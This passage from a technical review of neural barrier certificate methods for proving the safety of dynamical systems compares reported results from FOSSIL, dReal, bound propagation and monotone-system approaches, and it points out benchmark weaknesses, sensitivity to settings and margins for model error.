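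B = y − 0.1x − 0.2

is a valid certificate, with Ḃ below −0.018 on its boundary.

In the four Ratschan systems, sines appear in the equations but need not appear in the check. There ẋ₁ is close to 1 and ẋ₂ = x₃, and

B = −x₁ − 3.2x₂ − 0.945

is a certificate for all four sizes. It depends only on x₁ and x₂, whose rates of change contain no sine.

The Lyapunov system also has a linear certificate, since some of the additional tests by Kranzlmüller and colleagues produced one with a linear network. At least eleven of the thirteen problems therefore have one. Two Barriers has none. The point (2, 2) lies halfway between the initial states (1, 1) and (3, 3), and also halfway between the unsafe states (0.5, 3.5) and (3.5, 0.5). A linear B would have to be both nonpositive and positive there, so this problem requires a curved or bent boundary.

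These tests therefore measure how reliably a tool finds suitable weights. They provide little evidence about problems that need a neural network, especially in higher dimensions.

### How much depends on the settings

Kranzlmüller and colleagues reached a perfect success rate with set-based training by using ten different combinations of network, learning rate, momentum and splitting method across the thirteen systems. They list no settings for the other tools, so it is unclear how well they tuned those tools.

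The full results of the additional tests from the section on interval analysis show how much the choice matters. The linear network has one linear layer, the shallow network has one hidden layer of eight neurons, and the deep network has two hidden layers of five neurons each. The entries are success rates over ten runs, in the order linear, shallow, deep. The label 2-8 means two rounds of splitting with eight splits each.

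| Splitting | Linear system, 4 variables | Lyapunov | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-8 | 100%, 40%, 40% | 20%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 2-4 | 100%, 60%, 30% | 60%, 80%, 70% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 2-8 | 100%, 90%, 30% | 50%, 100%, 80% | 0%, 60%, 90% |
| 4-2 | 100%, 80%, 50% | 50%, 100%, 40% | 0%, 60%, 40% |

Of the 360 runs, 172 (48%) succeeded. No combination in the table reached 100% on Exponential. The main comparison used ten splits per round for Exponential, slightly finer than any setting tested here.

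A poor choice of network can also be very slow. On the linear system with the 4-2 splitting, the average time was 1.3 seconds for the linear network and 440 for the deep one.

The linear network can represent a certificate for the Exponential system, y − 0.1x − 0.2. Kranzlmüller and colleagues are therefore wrong to conclude from the bottom-right part of the table that the network is not expressive enough, an explanation that also appears in the section on interval analysis. Either the training must have missed this solution or the bounds must have been too loose to confirm it. If a run fails because of the training, a larger network would be the wrong remedy.

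### Checking larger networks

The networks in that comparison have at most ten neurons per hidden layer. The 2025 work on linear bound propagation checked much larger ones, with tanh activations. In its comparison with dReal, both verifiers checked the same trained networks.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
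| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

Bound propagation was more than 300 times faster than dReal on the two networks that dReal could finish checking, even on a modest graphics card with 6 GB of memory. Both programs checked the same functions, so this is good evidence about the checking step.

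The number of neurons is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to check. Four of the six networks have two layers of 64 neurons, yet one of them required about 2,000 times as many regions as another. The vector field, the number of variables and the certificate's margins all affect the number of regions.

All six networks passed, but the bound propagation paper tuned its training settings by automated search and describes learning as outside its main focus. The results show how long it takes to prove a good network valid, but not how many networks someone has to train before getting one.

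### Thousands of state variables

Alavi and colleagues certified systems three orders of magnitude larger, but only monotone ones. Their conditions extend K steps ahead, like those of the k-inductive certificates in the section on unknown equations. The table gives some of their largest cases, with times averaged over ten runs.

| System | Variables n | Steps K | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
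| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 542 s |
| Population model | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 s |
| Ribosome model | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 h |
| Oscillators, all connected | 9,000 | 2 | 9,007 | 396 s |
| Oscillators, power-grid layout | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 787 s |

Every sample count here equals n + 3K + 1, about the number needed to simulate three trajectories for K steps and evaluate one more point per variable.

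A single trajectory can be enough to prove safety, without a network. In all these problems, a state is unsafe when at least one variable exceeds a limit. Suppose a state z is at least as large as every initial state in every variable, and the system is simulated for K steps from z under the largest possible disturbance. If every state along the way is safe and the trajectory ends at or below z, the system is safe forever. Because the system is monotone, any trajectory that starts at or below z stays at or below the simulated one. After K steps it is at or below z again, and the argument repeats.

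The network also suits these problems unusually well, because its first branch takes only the largest state variable as input, and that variable alone determines whether a state is unsafe. Alavi and colleagues compared this design with two other monotone networks of nearly the same size on the population and traffic models. Neither of the others produced a certificate within twelve hours. They rightly add that this does not prove that the other designs cannot represent one. The comparison also leaves open which design would do better on unsafe sets of another shape.

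Without the multi-step conditions, even a small problem can require a lot of data. On a traffic model with two variables, the method had to divide the state space into 103,000 boxes to certify the system with K = 1, while four boxes were enough with K = 100.

### Results that do not carry over between papers

Reported results for FOSSIL vary widely with who ran it and on which system. Kranzlmüller and colleagues report 1.6 seconds and ten successes in ten runs for a system with nine variables. When Alavi and colleagues ran FOSSIL 2.0 on their population model, it took 47.5 seconds with two variables and did not converge within twelve hours with three. Both reports may well be accurate, since the nine-variable problem has a linear certificate that involves only two of its variables. But a user can't predict from either result how FOSSIL will perform on a new system with, for example, five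 variables.

Papers can also use the same name for different problems. In the Exponential system of Peruffo and colleagues, trajectories start near (−0.5, 0.5), and the unsafe disc is lower, around (0.7, −0.7). Since y falls over time, whether a trajectory reaches the disc depends on how x changes. Kranzlmüller and colleagues placed the unsafe set above the initial set, so no trajectory can reach it. Comparing the loop's 14 seconds in 2020 with FOSSIL's 0.1 seconds in 2026 would therefore be meaningless.

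Hardware differences are a smaller concern. Kranzlmüller and colleagues ran FOSSIL on a separate laptop because it would not install on theirs, but they note that the separate laptop was more powerful. Alavi and colleagues ran their method on a laptop and FOSSIL on a workstation with 160 gigabytes of memory. A factor of two or three in speed would not change the main results of either paper, but different sets or a better choice of network could reverse them.

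A fairer test would let the developers of each tool choose their own settings, on problems they had not seen. It would also include unsafe systems, on which a sound tool must never report success, and safe systems for which a simple linear search finds no certificate.

### Learned controllers

Barrier certificates matter most for AI when the system includes a learned controller. In the oscillator studies, Alavi and colleagues trained control networks together with the certificates. These networks, with up to 13,659 outputs, are the largest learned controllers in the experiments described here.

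The task is an easy control problem, however, because lowering an input to a monotone system never raises any state variable. If any controller can stay below the limits, one that always applies the lowest allowed input can too. A harder test would also require the controller to do something useful, such as keeping the oscillators synchronised at a chosen level.

The bound propagation paper includes an experiment on a cart that balances a pole, with four state variables and a motor force of up to 10 newtons. The paper certifies that at every state in a certain region, some allowed force satisfies the barrier condition. A separate controller has to choose that force at each moment. The safety requirement is that the cart stay within 2 metres of the centre. It places no limit on the pole's angle, but the model covers angles only up to 30 degrees. If the certified region reaches the edge of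 the model, the guarantee ends when the pole tips further than that.

The steering network of Tuncali and colleagues and the cartpole and quadrotor controllers of Li and colleagues, discussed earlier, show that verifiers can handle systems that contain a neural network. But the steering network has a quadratic certificate and the controllers have stability certificates, so they are not evidence about finding neural barrier certificates.

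All of these experiments ran on equations or simulators, so they do not measure how well a certificate holds on a physical machine. A rough calculation suggests that the margin for model error can be small. For the linear Darboux certificate, Ḃ comes within 0.069 of zero on the boundary, and the gradient of B has length 1.97. An error of 0.035 in the vector field could therefore break the proof. That is about 6% of the state's speed at the point where Ḃ is closest to zero. An engineer would have to measure the model error on the real machine and then require a certificate that tolerates a larger error.
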